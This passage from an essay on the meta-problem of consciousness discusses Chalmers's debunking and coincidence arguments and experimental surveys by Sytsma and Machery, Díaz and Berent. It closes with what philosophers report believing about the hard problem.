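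Chalmers adds that our causal relation to the things we perceive is complicated, but we may also represent it as a simple relation of awareness, much as in Graziano's theory. He suspects that people then sense that they are directly acquainted with both the qualities and their own awareness of them. Levine also thinks that acquaintance is the key to the meta-problem, though he still finds serious mysteries in it (*On the Meta-Problem*, 2019).

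This proposal accounts for more than Hobbes's does, but Chalmers admits that it is closer to a careful description of what needs explaining than to an explanation. It also doesn't explain why people readily accept that apples have no simple redness but refuse to accept that nobody feels pain, the difficulty Kammerer raised for illusionists. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have built a small program that produces reports somewhat like ours. It shows that researchers can study the matter by experiment, though it is too simple to show how people come to make such reports.

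Ryle and Hacker trace the puzzlement mainly to Descartes and to the misuse of words. Chalmers accepts that culture and language shape people's intuitions, but he thinks the intuitions have a deeper basis. He makes a similar point about Place's phenomenological fallacy, since many people who have stopped believing in inner objects still find the hard problem as hard as ever.

The view that "conscious" just means performing certain functions makes it hard to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Nagel complained in 1970 that Armstrong's version of this view left it "a complete mystery" why anyone had ever worried about other minds. If Anna's being in pain just meant that she was in a state with certain causes and effects, asking whether she was in pain should be no more troubling than asking about those causes and effects. By the same reasoning, the hard problem should bother people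 no more than the easy ones do. A type-A physicalist can answer that people often use a concept well without seeing what it involves, as Ryle's student of politics did with the British Constitution. But a tutor could quickly correct the student, and the physicalist still has to explain why the concept of consciousness misleads even people who have spent their careers analysing it.

### The debunking argument

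Some people argue that if psychologists can explain why people believe in gods without supposing that any exist, those beliefs are not justified. Chalmers constructs a parallel argument about experience.

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about experience that is independent of experience.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about experience are not justified.

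This resembles Rovelli's objection that a zombie would be just as convinced as we are, but it does not require zombies to be possible. Chalmers can repeat his two answers to that kind of objection, that Anna's pain is part of her belief about it and that her acquaintance with the pain justifies the belief. His new reply concerns the word "independent". A physicist could explain Anna's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing particles, light and neurons, without mentioning a table. Her belief would still be justified, because the particles make up the table and the table causes the belief. Line 2 is plausible only if experience neither causes nor makes up anything in the explanation, and solving the meta-problem would not show that.

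This is a good answer for a panpsychist, who thinks that experience does the causing that physics describes. It helps much less if experience has no effects, as naturalistic dualism seems to imply. Chalmers acknowledges this discomfort and bases a second argument on it, about intuitions rather than beliefs.

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about experience that is independent of experience.
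2. If there is, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
3. Their correctness is not a coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

Chalmers thinks the most promising answer is that experience itself plays the causal role in the processes that lead people to talk about it. Even then, he says, it can seem lucky that experience plays this role when something else might have.

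The argument from coincidence is a serious problem for dualists but little problem for type-B physicalists, who think that Anna's pain is a brain process and therefore causes what she says about it. Someone impressed by the argument could become a type-B physicalist and still think Chalmers's question is sensible, so the argument does not show that the question is confused.

White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem will settle anything. White argues that each of the main positions can explain why people report a hard problem, and that we cannot tell which explanation is right without already assuming one of the positions. That may be too pessimistic, because experiments could at least show whether the reports depend on something irrelevant, such as the choice of words. Fischer and Sytsma, in *Zombie Intuitions*, found such an effect when they compared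 descriptions using the word "zombie" with descriptions using "duplicate". This is a good reason to distrust judgements about "zombies", though a defender of the zombie argument can use the word "duplicate" instead.

### Do most people see a problem?

In 1997, Chalmers cited informal surveys in his favour. By 2018, he still assumed that the intuitions are widespread, but he called this an assumption that evidence could overturn and noted that psychologists had rarely tested it.

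In an influential 2010 study, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery gave philosophers and other people the same surveys about whether humans and robots could see red or feel pain. Both groups said that humans could do both. Most philosophers denied that a robot could do either, while the other participants tended to deny that it could feel pain but generally agreed that it could see red. Philosophers class seeing red and feeling pain together because there is something it is like to be in either state. Sytsma and Machery concluded that most people have no concept of this kind of state. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019) extended the study across cultures and drew the same conclusion.

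Chalmers replies that "see" can mean either having a visual experience or just detecting something, and that "feel pain" is much less likely to have the second meaning. People who say that a robot sees red may mean only that it detects red things. This is plausible, since people also say that an automatic door sees them coming. And even someone with no general concept of experience can wonder why a damaged tooth hurts.

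In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz therefore asked directly about pain. He recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and told most of them about research linking the feeling of pain to activity in the dorsal posterior insula, a part of the brain. They then rated two claims from 1 to 6. The table shows how many agreed with each claim (rated it above 3).

| Study | People | What they read first | Neural activity "fully explains" the properties of pain | The feeling of pain "is just" neural activity |
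|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 58 | The findings | 81% | 79% |
| 1b | 64 | All, some or none of the findings | 81% | 77% |
| 2a | 60 | The findings, and a statement that their meaning is controversial | 47% | 57% |

In study 1a, people agreed that pain is neural activity about as strongly as they agreed that water is H2O. Opinion divided once Díaz mentioned the controversy. Some of those who denied that pain is just neural activity gave as their reason that pain is something more, and others that brain science is still at an early stage. Only 15 of the 60 participants gave the first reason, and the people classifying the answers often disagreed.

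A fourth study, with 119 people, combined four questions into one scale. 41% leaned towards seeing a problem, 48% leaned against it, and 11% were exactly in the middle. People who thought the research was good and fairly complete were less likely to see a problem. Neither a tendency to examine one's own feelings nor success at trick questions that reward reflection made a significant difference. Díaz concludes that few people see a hard problem, and that the view of those who do reflects dissatisfaction with the science.

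Díaz's results count against Chalmers's informal surveys, but they don't support a conclusion this strong. Type-B physicalists agree that pain is just neural activity, and many of them still see an explanatory gap. The participants may also have understood "explained" loosely. In the fourth study, they slightly agreed, on average, both that neural activity fully explains the properties of pain and that it "cannot explain what is like to feel pain". The link with opinions about the science is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks brain activity could never explain pain may rate the research as incomplete for that reason. Díaz tried to rule this out by using people's tendency to examine their feelings to measure how well they know their own experience. But the questionnaire asked about things like the value of being in touch with one's emotions, which has little to do with noticing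 what a toothache is like.

More recent evidence suggests that people are divided over whether consciousness is physical. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a survey in which participants answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more inclined to say that consciousness is not physical. This answer may reflect religious teaching as much as anything people notice about their experience.

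If the intuitions are far from universal, Chalmers has less reason to place the burden of proof on type-A physicalists. Irvine, a philosopher who denies that there is a genuine hard problem, argues that the possibility of such variation limits what a solution to the meta-problem can look like and creates a difficulty for realists about consciousness. Chalmers can reply that people may have an intuition but set it aside because they trust science more, though this would make the intuition harder to detect in a survey. The surveys also do not help his critics show that the question is senseless, because someone who agrees that pain is just neural activity has answered a question about pain and has presumably understood it.

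### The state of the science

Hakwan Lau and Matthias Michel offered a social and historical explanation in *A Socio-Historical Take on the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2019). They argue that, because of how the field developed, the neuroscience of consciousness has not been good at establishing basic facts, and that people expect more ambitious explanations from it than they need. The gap between these expectations and the research results could make consciousness seem uniquely hard to explain.

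This fits Díaz's finding that people who think well of the science see less of a problem, and it may also explain why some researchers are pessimistic. But it doesn't explain why Leibniz and Huxley were puzzled long before there was a neuroscience of consciousness. Leibniz imagined seeing every part of his thinking machine, so his puzzle was not about missing data. Lau and Michel could say that he expected too much of an explanation, but they would then need an argument about explanation as well as a history of the field.

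### Intuitive dualism

The psychologist Iris Berent traces the hard problem to two biases that people have before they learn any philosophy. One is intuitive dualism, the tacit belief that minds are immaterial and distinct from bodies. Paul Bloom, another psychologist, has proposed that this belief comes from a clash between two systems that develop early in life. We expect objects to move only when something touches them, but we explain people's movements by their beliefs and desires, so minds seem exempt from physics. The other bias is essentialism, the belief that living things have an inner nature, which people tend to locate in the body.

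Berent (2023), in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology*, tested this account on the story of Mary. In the first experiment, she analysed the answers of 25 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how transformative it would be for Mary to see a red rose for the first time and how likely this was to show up in a brain scan. They also rated the case of Jack, a billiards champion who learns from a physics course the laws behind shots he used to play by feel. Participants found Mary's experience transformative and expected it to show up in her brain, but they did not find Jack's new knowledge transformative or expect it to show up in his. The result was similar when 57 people considered either Mary or Susan, a painter who learns the science of colour.

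In a third experiment, 29 people imagined that Mary's first rose either appeared too briefly for her to notice it or stayed in clear view. They thought consciously seeing the rose was more transformative than the unnoticed glimpse and more likely to show up in her brain. People who rated it higher on one question tended to rate it higher on the other. Berent argues that if people sensed that experience is not physical, and found Mary's story striking for that reason, the ratings should not have been correlated. On her account, Mary's experience seems important because it seems to change her body, where people locate her inner nature.

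The experiments help explain why the story is striking, but they are a poor test of Chalmers's view. He thinks that laws of nature tie every experience to a brain process, so he too would expect a scan to change when Mary sees red. He claims that nobody could work out from the scan what seeing red is like, and Berent did not ask about that. She acknowledges that her predictions rest on assumptions that go beyond what Chalmers wrote, and that those assumptions may be at fault.

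Berent (2024), in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”*, concludes that our intuitions about consciousness cannot simply reflect what it is, because it seems ethereal when we think about zombies and bodily when we think about Mary. This is a fair reason for caution, but none of her five experiments involved zombies. A dualist can also accept both intuitions, since an experience may be tied to the body without being physical.

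Intuitive dualism may also persist in people who reject dualism. In *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, Berent and Sansiveri (2025) had people sort words as quickly as they could. A participant might press one key if a word belonged under either "mind" or "airy", and another key if it belonged under neither. In an experiment with 60 people, participants were faster and more accurate when "mind" shared a key with "airy" than when it shared one with "solid". The pattern was reversed for "body". The 16 participants who had rejected both dualism and an afterlife in questionnaires were also more accurate when "mind" was paired with "airy", but not faster. In a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 80 people, the 28 who rejected dualism were both faster and more accurate with that pairing.

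These results could help explain why even convinced materialists would still feel drawn to dualism, as Papineau expects. But the experiments used "knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion" as their words for "mind", and a physicalist can agree that an opinion is not solid in the way a brick is. Also, according to Berent, people regard knowledge and belief as especially ethereal and seeing as more bodily. If intuitive dualism were the main source of the hard problem, people should find beliefs harder to explain than toothaches, but they seem to find toothaches harder. Essentialism may explain why seeing red matters more to us than learning physics, but not why seeing red should be harder to explain.

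Even a complete psychological explanation of why people believe there is a hard problem would not show that the belief is false. If Bloom is right, we have an inborn tendency to see other people as having beliefs and desires, and other people do have them. A psychological explanation would matter more if it showed that we would believe in a hard problem whether or not there was one, because our finding the belief compelling would then be weak evidence for it.

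### What philosophers think

Professional philosophers know the arguments better than Díaz's participants did. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about twice as many accepted the hard problem as rejected it. On consciousness itself, about 33% favoured functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory, 8% panpsychism and 5% eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists. Dualists and panpsychists make up less than a third, so many of those who accept the hard problem must hold some other view, as one would expect if type-B physicalism is common. An earlier round, which Chalmers and David Bourget published in 2014, found that 56% accepted physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it. In that round, too, 16% said that zombies are inconceivable.

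Philosophers' survey answers depend on training and argument as well as intuition, and people who find the problem gripping may be more likely to become philosophers. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to how natural the intuition is, and a majority of philosophers can be wrong. The surveys are better evidence about whether the question makes sense, because most of those who accept it are fluent speakers who have had many chances to hear that it doesn't. If they are all misusing a word, their mistake is much harder to detect than the one made by Ryle's visitor, who asked where the University was.
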